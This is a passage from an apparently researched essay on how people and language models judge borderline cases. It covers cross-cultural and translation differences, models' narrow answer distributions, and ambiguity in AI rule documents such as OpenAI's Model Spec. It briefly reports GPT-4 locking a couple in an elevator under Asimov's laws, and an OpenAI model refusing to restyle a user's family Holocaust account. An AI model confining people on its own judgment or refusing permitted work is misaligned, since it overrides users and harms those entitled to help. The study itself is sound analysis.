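One of the comments that split the regions in Davani and colleagues' study complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. The majority found it offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in the other four regions. With so few raters, a regional majority may be two people out of three. If 60% of people in every region found a comment offensive, a three-person panel would still reach the opposite verdict 35% of the time, so about three of the eight regions would seem to disagree with the rest.

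### When the word changes with the language

Translation can also cause differences between countries. Dutch speakers usually translate "vehicle" as *voertuig*, which mainly covers things that travel on land, and have another word, *vaartuig*, for boats. If Americans split evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle and the Dutch mostly deny that it is a *voertuig*, the two groups may still agree completely about canoes. Legal terms have the same problem. German law reserves *Mord*, the usual translation of "murder", for killings with special features such as greed or treachery, and calls other intentional killings *Totschlag*. A German who says that an intentional killing wasn't *Mord* may be no more lenient than an English juror who calls it murder.

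Native speakers translated the statements about possible laws into eight languages, and the research team checked the translations by translating them back. This catches gross errors but would miss any difference in meaning between "murder" and *Mord*, because each is the standard translation of the other. The hardest word was "could", which can mean that something is possible or that it is allowed. Someone who takes it in the second sense might say that laws "could not" be secret because they *should* not be. The researchers therefore asked participants how they had understood the task. Among the minority who hadn't mixed the two senses, the gap was about the same, at 50% versus 78%.

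Davani and her coauthors avoided translation by showing everyone the comments in English, but this limited the study to people who read English well, who may not be typical of Brazil or Egypt. It also didn't ensure that everyone understood the comments equally well. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Native English speakers are unlikely to have understood less, so some participants in other regions may have misread comments and rated them anyway.

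Researchers could separate the effects of language and culture by asking bilingual people about the canoe in both languages. If a Dutch woman says the canoe is a "vehicle" but not a *voertuig*, the words differ in meaning. Researchers could also avoid the disputed word by describing the facts and asking about the consequence, such as whether the canoeist should pay the fine.

### Whose values GPT shared

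*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the survey answers of OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The questions came from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as trust, religion and justice. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries like Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across 49 countries, the greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its population (a correlation of −0.70).

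Similarity also rose with average income (0.85), so these correlations can't show whether culture or wealth matters more. The survey measures values, not verdicts on borderline cases, but another test in the study concerned classification. The task was to pick which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and a beard, belong together. Hair can be paired with a beard because they are the same kind of thing, or with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. GPT tended to group things by kind, much as Dutch, Finnish and Swedish people did. This might affect borderline cases too, since someone who thinks about what things are used for has more reason to group a canoe with cars.

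According to IT Brief Australia, Atari's team repeated the analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and got largely the same results. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires about values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, so the developer's nationality doesn't determine whose values a model reflects.

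### Asking in Hindi

Two studies tested whether a model's moral verdicts in a given language match those of the people who speak it. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, gave 19 models dilemmas in 107 languages about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They compared the models' answers with about 40 million human answers from an earlier online experiment. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages. For one set of these dilemmas, speakers of each language had supplied the verdicts.

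| | Farid: match with native speakers (1 is best) | Jin: distance from human preferences (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Russian | 0.57 | |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The second column is for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the three models closest to people. Its distance from people can be as large as 2.45. The model was closer to people in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and most models did no better in widely spoken languages. So the English advantage that Farid and colleagues found doesn't hold for every moral question. The low score they found for Hindi may also partly reflect disagreement among the Hindi speakers, which would limit how well any model could do.

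Neither study suggests that switching languages makes a model adopt the local morality. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by Llama's preferences, English, Finnish and Chinese ended up together, a grouping that doesn't seem to follow culture. In the study by Farid's team, scores on a set of dilemmas with verdicts from Chinese annotators were better in Russian and English than in Chinese. The model the team examined most closely reasoned mainly about consequences in five of the six languages.

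Some of the change between languages may be a response to new wording. When Jin's team paraphrased the dilemmas within a language, at least four of five versions got the same answer in only 76% of cases. To attribute changed verdicts to Hindi, a researcher has to show that verdicts change more often after translation into Hindi than after a paraphrase.

Language may affect models' verdicts more in unclear cases than in clear ones. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, gave six models stories in nine languages about matters such as bribery and tax evasion. Some versions said explicitly that institutions had failed, while others left this open. Ratings of the open versions varied more across languages than ratings of stories about private matters, such as deceiving a friend, but not significantly more than ratings of the explicit versions. Even the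 most variable open story had a standard deviation across languages of only about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

Powdthavee also tested whether verdicts on the open stories differed more between languages whose countries differ more in corruption, rule of law and press freedom. The correlation was 0.16 across all nine languages, which was not significant, and 0.52 without Chinese. He gives reasons for treating Chinese as an exception, but he excluded it after seeing the data, and he calls for a new test. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that the models' verdicts in Bengali match those of Bengali speakers, because he didn't ask any Bengali speakers for their verdicts.

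### Naming a nationality

Haslett and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a Chinese person moved its values only slightly toward those of Chinese people. Prompting in Chinese also had only a slight effect.

A larger shift in a model's answers isn't necessarily better. Suppose 80% of Americans and 60% of people in another country would excuse a man who hit someone by mistake. A model that goes from 80% to 75% when given a persona from that country has barely moved, while one that goes to 10% has exaggerated the difference into a stereotype. Both shifts are in the right direction, so a researcher needs the local percentage to tell whether the persona helped.

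PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports that when models estimated the moral concerns of people in different countries, they consistently overestimated those of people in Western countries, such as the United States and Canada. A model given a national persona would repeat these errors if it relied on the same beliefs. For now, prompting a model in a population's language or assigning it a nationality isn't a reliable way to get that population's verdicts. These studies also didn't test legal concepts like consent or negligence.

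### Whose concept is "the" human concept?

Jin and her coauthors note that most tests of models' morality are in English and use American participants. The same is true of many experiments on borderline cases, including those on insurance claims and consent. A model that matches the results of these experiments has matched the judgments of Americans answering in English. Evidence from other countries and languages is needed to show that it has mastered a concept shared across cultures.

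Some patterns appear across many cultures. Multinational teams have replicated Knobe's result about the chairman, people in 15 countries mostly followed a rule's text, and virtually every society that Barrett's team visited excused self-defense. If a model shows these patterns, it is reasonable to call them human, although their strength varies from place to place.

The claim is much weaker for judgments that depend on what someone knew. The diner whose daughter hid a puppy in her bag didn't know she was breaking the restaurant's dog ban. Most people in Los Angeles would probably excuse her, and a model that did the same would score well on an American benchmark. On Yasawa, where an honest mistake didn't excuse a man who hit someone, people might say that she broke the rule and is to blame. If they did, the model would be wrong about their concept, and a benchmark with only American answers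 couldn't detect the error.

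## Whether models reproduce the spread of human answers

A model can match the majority answer of the relevant population without reflecting how divided that population is. Suppose 70% of people call a horse-drawn sleigh a vehicle and 30% don't. If a model always says "yes" for the sleigh, as it does for a bus, its answers don't show that the sleigh is a borderline case.

### Why agreement and spread conflict

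Suppose 70% of people answer "yes" to a borderline case. A model that always says "yes" agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that says "yes" in 70% of its runs agrees only 58% of the time, because the model and the person both say "yes" in 49% of cases (0.7²) and both say "no" in 9% (0.3²). Two randomly chosen people also agree 58% of the time. A model that reproduces the spread of human answers therefore agrees with people less often than one that always gives the majority answer.

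No compromise does better. If the model says "yes" with probability q, it agrees with a random person at a rate of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which keeps rising until q reaches 1. Even with a 51–49 split, always giving the majority answer produces the most agreement. A developer who rewards a model for agreeing with individual raters therefore teaches it to drop minority answers, whether or not anyone wants that.

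The conflict disappears if the model states the percentage of people who would answer "yes" instead of giving a verdict. Its penalty can then be the squared difference between the share it states, s, and a random person's answer, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". When 70% of people answer "yes", the average penalty is 0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s². This is 0.30 if the model states 100% and falls to its minimum of 0.21 if it states 70%.

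### A thousand runs with one answer

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* reports about a thousand runs of GPT-3.5 on each of 14 psychology studies, at a temperature of 1. In six studies, including the one on Knobe's chairman, nearly all runs gave the same answer to a central question on which people were divided. Of 6,842 people, 17% thought it permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others, but GPT-3.5 gave that answer in none of its 1,030 runs.

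Such unanimity doesn't necessarily reflect a firm view. When the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order, the share of runs giving "strongly conservative" as their politics fell from over 99% to zero, and over 99% now gave "strongly liberal". Nearly all runs had praised the chairman in the original order, but 96% answered "no praise" in the reversed one.

Later tests, including those on reasonable quantities and rule violations, also found that models' answers varied less than people's, though by a smaller margin. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks such as predicting people's moves in economic games and their answers to personality questionnaires. General-purpose models predicted the average response better than models specially trained on behavioral data, but they underestimated how much people's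 responses differ. These tasks don't involve borderline cases of a concept, but the results suggest that models newer than GPT-3.5 still have this problem.

### What training on human preferences does

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on how well they predict the distribution of human answers in 20 datasets. A score of 0 is no better than guessing that people split evenly across the options, and 100 is a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

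They also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which usually includes training on human preferences. Where people mostly agreed, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, measured by entropy, which runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when people split evenly. Above an entropy of about 0.8, tuning made the predictions worse. For a yes/no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76–24, so the sleigh, at 70–30, falls in the range where tuning tends to do this.

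Hu and colleagues explain this by what each stage of training rewards. Training on text prediction heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people do write, so the model has to give minority answers some probability. Preference training rewards the answers raters like best, which favors concentrating on one of them. Across all questions, tuning still helped more than it hurt. Hu and colleagues estimate that its direct effect, probably from better instruction-following, added 6.5 points, while the narrower range of answers subtracted 1.7.

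The comparison is imperfect. Hu and colleagues read the answer probabilities of the untuned models but asked the tuned ones to state percentages, because tuned models do better that way. A tuned model that simply answers the question would probably show an even larger loss.

Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may make models worse at predicting how human answers divide. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models trained this way with ordinary chat models on labels for hate speech, emotion and helpfulness. On items that closely divided human raters, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning models' explanations and found that most were based on the assumption that all raters would apply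 the guidelines the same way. Telling the chat models to think step by step usually improved their predictions, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

### Ways of recovering the split

The simplest method is to read the probability a model gives each answer, but that number reflects how strongly the model favors an answer rather than how many people would give it. For example, a model could put 99% on "yes" for the sleigh because it correctly predicts the majority answer, even if many people would say "no". Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found a mismatch even when the prompt included the correct probability. They told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked for a simulated flip, and the models' answer probabilities were far from the figure in the prompt.

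They then compared several methods on survey questions about politics, global issues and books. The table gives each method's average distance from the human distribution, in percentage points. For a yes/no question, this is the gap between the model's share of "yes" answers and the human share.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model states the percentages | 23 | 24 |
| Model writes out 30 sample answers | 28 | 33 |
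| Answer probabilities, adjusted by temperature | 27 | 47 |
| Answer probabilities, unadjusted | 55 | 50 |
| Guessing an even split | 36 | 36 |

Both models' raw probabilities did worse than guessing an even split. Adjusting the temperature helped GPT-4 a great deal, but a single temperature can't correct each question separately. Raising it from 1 to about 5.4 lowers a 99% probability of "yes" to 70%, which would match the human answers for the sleigh. If the model also gave "yes" 99% for the bus, that would drop to 70% too. And if the model favors the minority answer, no temperature will put the majority answer ahead.

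Giving models personas has helped little. GPT-3.5 condemned pushing the man in all 982 runs in which it answered as a person with random demographic traits. When Russo and colleagues gave models the age and gender of Reddit commenters, or traits inferred from their commenting history, the results were slightly worse than those of the GPT models without personas, which differed from the human percentages by 25 points on average. A panel of different models did a little better, with an average gap of 22 points. Alignment with the human verdicts improved more, by 64%, when the researchers told models to reason from values that people often cite on a given topic.

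Calibration also draws on human answers, correcting a model's percentages against known survey results. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that calibration helped more consistently than adding demographic details to the prompt. For example, when Claude 3.5's percentages came from its answers to paraphrased questions, their match with one set of surveys rose from 66 to 85 with calibration but fell to 65 with demographic details. The percentages it stated directly scored 89 without either adjustment.

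### When the stated split and the answer differ

Asking for percentages is therefore the best method that takes little compute, but the percentages may not match how the model itself would answer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict public opinion in particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the option a model gave the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose.

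The percentages that models state also tend to be too even. Their average entropy was 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.77 for people's answers and 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' answer probabilities. This can make a model look well informed when it isn't. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to one model's stated percentages, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly, so a near-even guess fitted them well.

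Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of a model's stated estimate of how people would answer and the model's own answer probabilities. Suppose the stated estimate is that 40% of people would answer "yes", but the model itself answers "yes" with a probability of 99%. Giving the model's own answer a weight of one-fifth produces an average of 52%, which makes "yes" the top answer. Across six models, this method raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 72% to 96%, but it also increased the distance from the human distribution from 29 to 34 points. The stated estimates are therefore a better guide to how the public splits.

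The labeling experiments involve the same choice of target. Ni and colleagues found that percentages stated by the model predicted human disagreement better than repeated sampling did, but sampling better identified the majority label. However, their sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so a model that gave the same answer ten times was following the prompt.

### Three lexicographers and three models

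Experts disagree too, so another test is whether models differ from experts more than experts differ from each other. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers choose which dictionary sense a word had in each of 363 sentences. The researchers chose hard cases, where leading models had disagreed with the existing label. All three experts agreed on only 35.5% of the sentences when the senses were finely divided, and on 63.1% when closely related senses were merged.

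One example sentence says that a court finds "no evidence" that passion drove a jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", a basis for belief, and the third chose the legal sense. The coarse version merges the two senses, so the disagreement disappears.

The researchers then compared the experts with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on 307 of the sentences. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

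| | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographer with lexicographer | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| Lexicographer with model | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| Model with model | 0.788 | 0.932 |

With coarse senses, a model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but with fine senses it agreed significantly less. Merging senses can only raise agreement, but random merges of the same size raised the models' accuracy only about half as much as the coarse groups did, so the coarse groups capture distinctions that people and models confuse. The coarse result is of limited use to a lawyer, because a case may depend on a fine distinction, such as whether "evidence" has its legal sense.

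The last row is the most relevant to the spread of answers. At the coarse level, each model agrees with the lexicographers about as well as they agree with one another, but the three models together are much more uniform than the three lexicographers. The models sometimes divide as the lexicographers do. In a sentence about "the best thing we can do", for example, both groups split two to one over the same two senses. But the models also share errors, as when all three read "negotiation text" in a way that every lexicographer rejected. The gap between lexicographers and models may be larger than the table suggests, because the researchers dropped 29 sentences on which the lexicographers couldn't reach a majority.

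### One answer for a thousand school districts

Suppose a thousand school districts have to decide whether a novel with one veiled bedroom scene depicts "sex acts" and should be removed. Staff in 700 districts would say "yes" and remove the book, while staff in the other 300 would keep it. If every district instead followed the same model, and it always gave the majority answer, all thousand would remove the book.

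Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this kind of settlement "ambiguity collapse". A model picks one reading of a term that legitimately has several, and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. Courts also settle open terms, but a named judge gives reasons and the losing side can appeal. A chatbot's answer usually comes without such a procedure, and users may take it as final instead of as one opinion. Its reading can also become hard to undo. If social scientists use a model to label posts as "toxic", later studies may treat its labels as facts. In diplomacy, states sometimes sign a treaty only because a clause is open enough for each to read in its own way, so fixing its meaning can destroy the agreement.

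These drawbacks are plausible, but the paper mostly supports them with arguments and examples and doesn't measure their size. It also accepts that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. Uniform answers also have a benefit, since a student's access to a novel shouldn't depend on which librarian was on duty. Losing the dissent of the 300 districts matters if their staff had reasons that other districts could have considered, but much less if they would have decided differently the following month, as many of the Princeton students did about the parachute.

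### One speaker or a crowd

One defense of a model that always gives the same answer is that it resembles a single speaker, so its answers need not vary like a crowd's. People don't fault a woman for always calling the sleigh a vehicle just because 30% of her neighbors disagree. A model that varied its answers to match that split would be worse, because 30% of users would get the minority answer by chance rather than because of anything in their cases.

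This is a good reply for a model that advises people or decides cases. It fails for a model that stands in for a population, like Kruse's simulated survey respondents, because the simulation is meant to measure how people's answers split. Besides giving her own verdict, a competent speaker can usually say that other people would classify the sleigh differently, and it is reasonable to ask the same of a model.

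Ni and colleagues tested how well models recognize which items people disagree about. For each item, they calculated p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who applied the label. This is zero when everyone agrees and highest at an even split. They then correlated it with the same quantity calculated from the model's stated percentages. The language models' best correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five labeling tasks, so they recognized contested items only modestly well. Some of the shortfall is noise in the human data, because each item had few raters. But much smaller models trained on thousands of human labels did better on four of the five tasks, so noise doesn't explain all of it. The language models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

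Another approach uses inconsistency in a model's verdicts to identify cases where people would disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy and sends it to human policymakers if the verdicts differ. This works only if the model's verdicts vary where people disagree. GPT-5 gave fairly stable verdicts on insurance scenarios while matching people's judgments poorly, so a system built on it could miss many contested claims. Asking the model how people would split doesn't require its own verdicts to vary.

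A model could also call too many cases contested. The cases that *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, lists as contested include two on which the human raters agreed completely. A fair test therefore has to include clear cases and count how often the model calls them contested. If a model adds "people disagree about this" to both the bus and the sleigh, the user can't tell from its answers which case is contested.

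## What disagreement means for rules written for AI

AI companies write vague words into the rules for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists preventing "serious harm to users or others" among its goals. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including minimizing harm and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Competent readers can disagree about which consequences are foreseeable and which norms are relevant.

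Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models listed principles for choosing between two possible responses. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from it. One requires a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", and another requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that Anthropic's newer constitution emphasizes character and virtue. Those words have borderline cases, as do the two rules quoted above.

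Vague words in written principles affect a model's behavior through training. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model picks which of two responses better fits a randomly chosen principle, and developers use these choices to train another model. If the judging model counts hurt feelings as harm in one comparison and only physical injury in the next, the training signal is inconsistent.

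He and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. Under the same wording of the law, it later released them because keeping them there might do more harm.

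### Scoring a rule by its cases

A researcher can find out how much a rule leaves open by asking people to apply it to cases and measuring how often they disagree. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turned this idea into a score called DELTA. Raters read a rule and a case, then say whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who says only "permits" counts as 1, one who says only "prohibits" counts as 0, and one who says "no" to both questions counts as 0.5. If x is the average over all raters, then

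disagreement on the case = 4x(1 − x).

If a share x of the pooled verdicts on a case go one way and the rest go the other, two verdicts drawn at random conflict with probability 2x(1 − x). This is never more than one-half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. A rule's DELTA score is the average of the doubled value over all the cases.

Suppose a rule forbids an AI assistant to help anyone track another person without that person's consent, and 30 raters judge three requests. In the first, a woman wants to track her husband, who agreed after she told him the app was only for finding lost phones. In the second, a man wants to track a bicycle he rents out while a customer is riding it. In the third, a mother wants to track her six-year-old. With invented verdicts, the scores are:

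| | Verdicts | x | Indecision within raters | Disagreement between raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived husband | 15 permit, 15 prohibit | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rented bicycle | 30 undecided | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Six-year-old | 27 permit, 3 prohibit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The two middle columns always add up to the total. The first is the average of 4v(1 − v), where v is a single rater's verdict, so only undecided raters increase it. The second is four times the variance of the verdicts across raters.

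The husband and bicycle cases both get the maximum score, but they need different remedies. In the husband case, raters have firm and opposite views on whether consent obtained by a lie counts, so whoever settles that question will overrule half of them. No rater has a firm view about the bicycle case, so adding a sentence to the rule could settle it without overruling anyone.

But a verdict of 0.5 doesn't always mean that a rule is unclear. Dong and colleagues give the example of a student who uses AI to quiz herself when her school's policy is that students cannot use AI for their homework. Raters may say that the policy neither permits nor prohibits this because it is about something else. If all 30 raters said so, they would agree completely, and the case would still score 1. Someone who gives a firm answer today also counts as decided in the score, even if she would reverse her answer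 in a month, as some of the Princeton students did.

### Real and simulated raters

Collecting hundreds of human verdicts on every draft of a rule is expensive, so Dong and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply them. They wrote 20 policies on campus speech, ranging from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to rules modeled on the American legal test for incitement, and paraphrased 20 real campus controversies to use as cases. Ten Republicans, ten Independents and ten Democrats rated each policy. For the simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote out what each of a range of personas valued and worried about, then answered as that persona.

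The simulated and human scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48, but with only 20 policies the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8. On this evidence, simulated raters might help pick out the vaguest of many drafts for testing with people, but they couldn't reliably tell which of two similar drafts is vaguer.

Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity on a scale from 1 to 7 worked much worse. Telling the model to imagine scenarios and consider how far people with different views would disagree hardly helped. The researchers then constructed 20 policies whose apparent clarity differed from their actual clarity, so that some sounded decisive but would divide the raters. The simulated raters correctly ranked the ten policies designed for consensus as the ten least ambiguous, while the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The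 researchers designed this set to expose the weakness of direct ratings, so it doesn't show how often direct ratings fail on ordinary rules.

Models do better when researchers ask what percentage of people would give each answer to a particular question. This may be because the question describes a specific case. Someone who reads only the words "without that person's consent" may not think of the deceived husband.

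### Five models and fifty-six rules

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. For yes/no verdicts, with p as the share who say that a response complies with a rule,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Like DELTA's case score, this runs from 0 to 1. A 27–3 split has an entropy of 0.47.

Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families applied the 56 rules to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one dissented in over 85% of conversations.

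Part of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers adapted the rules. Anthropic's principles are used to compare two responses, whereas the adapted rules set requirements for every response. A soup recipe doesn't indicate a desire to benefit humanity, and models can reasonably disagree about whether it breaks a rule that requires responses to do so.

The researchers tried two methods from law to reduce disagreement. In one, they gave all five models the same canon of interpretation, a rule of thumb that courts use to read statutes. They wrote twelve canons, including one to read a rule narrowly by its text and one to read it broadly by its purpose. A canon usually reduced disagreement on the five most divisive rules, but only a few of the twelve helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Without a canon, all five models tended toward broad readings.

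The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model proposed revisions, and a second judged conversations under each of the twelve canons, which showed how much the verdicts varied with the way a rule was read. The table shows the average entropy over 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used for the revisions.

| Original: a response must | Revision: a response must | Before | After |
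|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
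| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. The soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, but it doesn't promote it either, so it clearly satisfies the new rule. Much of the improvement may come from ordinary conversations like this one, so it doesn't show that the canons now lead to the same verdict when a user asks for an essay arguing that solitary confinement isn't torture. It also doesn't show that different models would agree, because a single model applied all twelve canons.

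### When several principles apply

The principles in a specification can favor different responses. Suppose a specification values brevity, politeness and accuracy, and one response is shorter and more polite while the other is more accurate. A judge who counts the principles favoring each response will choose the first, but a judge who cares most about accuracy will choose the second.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had models infer lists of principles from data on which of two chatbot responses people preferred. They then applied each list both by giving it to a model as judge and by counting how many principles favored each response. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Rewriting the principles to make them clearer raised agreement to 78%, though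 both figures are uncertain by about four points.

In a separate comparison of judgments on single principles, two different models that both considered a principle relevant agreed on which response it favored about 73% of the time. The same model judging twice agreed with itself 81% of the time. Most of the disagreement between models therefore seems to come from randomness within each model, and a smaller part from models reading the principle differently. A company could reduce the randomness by taking the majority judgment from several runs, but the models would still read the principle differently.

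Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested a real specification, an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and had five OpenAI models respond. Three models from different companies then judged whether the responses complied with the specification.

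| | Random requests | Requests on which the OpenAI models differed most |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five responses flagged | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

We should partly expect the result in the first row, because five very different responses are more likely to include a bad one. The second row is more informative, because at least one of five widely varying responses should usually comply. When none does, the specification's requirements may conflict. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found, for example, that helping with a request could violate a safety principle while refusing it violated the principle of assuming good intentions. Sharper definitions would not necessarily remove this conflict between principles.

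Pairs of judges agreed on only 68–77% of responses. In one case, a user asked for his great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the OpenAI model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because OpenAI's specification lets a model push back on requests that run counter to the user's interests, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because the specification lets users have their own material transformed. The models in this study are old, and OpenAI has since revised the specification, so the percentages may no longer hold.

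### What a rule-writer can do

A rule writer could tighten the tracking rule by adding that consent obtained by deception doesn't count. That would settle the deceived husband's case in advance for every user and every model. Tightening works best when the same doubt keeps coming up and the writer knows which answer she wants. But the added words have their own borderline cases. For example, the woman may not have lied about the app but only failed to mention what it was for. A more precise rule also catches cases it shouldn't. A rule that requires written consent would stop a man from tracking his father, who has dementia and wanders off at night. And if Waismann was right about open texture, no amount of tightening will cover every case.

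She could instead add decided cases. In 2023, Kevin Feng and coauthors proposed building "case repositories" for AI alignment. Experts would identify the features that matter in a field, a language model would generate variations of typical questions, and members of the public would judge them. This suits concepts that people can apply more easily than they can define. Two examples could together convey a distinction that philosophers and lawyers have struggled to put into words. Tracking a husband might be forbidden in one, where he was deceived about the app's purpose, but allowed in the other, where he was deceived only about its price.

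But cases help only if they are borderline. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's October 2026 update have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. Even with well-chosen examples, the reader has to decide which precedent to follow, because a new case will resemble one in some ways and another in others. If the public is split on a case, recording the majority verdict as the correct one hides the dissent, as it does in labeled data.

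A third option is to fix an interpreter, for example by making one version of one model the authority on what the rule means. A developer could then check in advance how the rule would apply to her product. A milder form is to fix a method of interpretation. OpenAI has said that the Model Spec's preamble should help resolve ambiguity in how to apply the rest. But a fixed interpreter can be consistently wrong, as GPT-5 often was about insurance claims. When the company replaces the interpreter with a newer model, the rule may start to forbid different things even though its wording is the same. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also object that this kind of arrangement moves the power to settle a word's meaning from publicly accountable people to whoever designs the model.

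The assistant could also refer contested requests to people. That makes sense for rare, high-stakes decisions, where a wrong answer does more harm than a delay, but it would be impractical for a busy service. If a million requests arrive each day, 2% of them are contested and each review takes five minutes, the company needs about 200 full-time reviewers. A single reviewer also doesn't resolve an even split, since the outcome depends on who gets the case. Referral does provide someone who can give reasons and be held responsible. Dong and colleagues cite work by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang which suggests that more context helps when individuals are unsure, and that deliberation helps when they disagree. That suggests giving reviewers more facts in the bicycle case and having them discuss the husband case.

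Finally, the author could leave room for judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. This is the only response that deals directly with unforeseen cases, and it lets a model help the son whose father has dementia. Some vagueness may even make people more careful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention evidence that removing overly specific traffic signs and markings can reduce speeds and accidents, because drivers pay more attention to each other.

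The risk is that the model's judgment replaces the user's. The new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". According to He and colleagues, constitutional AI also has no counterpart to the appeals that can correct a bad reading of a broad legal standard.

Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not win more support across opposing groups in four online public discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. In another dataset, fewer people strongly agreed with ambiguous statements, while opposition barely changed. The researchers measured ambiguity with simulated raters, though. Vague wording may still help states agree on a treaty, since negotiators may behave differently from people voting online.

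These responses can be combined, and the two parts of the DELTA score can help in choosing among them. If raters are undecided, clearer wording or a few close examples will probably help. If they are firmly divided, better drafting can't make them agree, and it seems better for the rule's author to choose openly, with reasons, than to let a model choose without anyone knowing. Relying on judgment is safest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

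### Cases that a system seeks out

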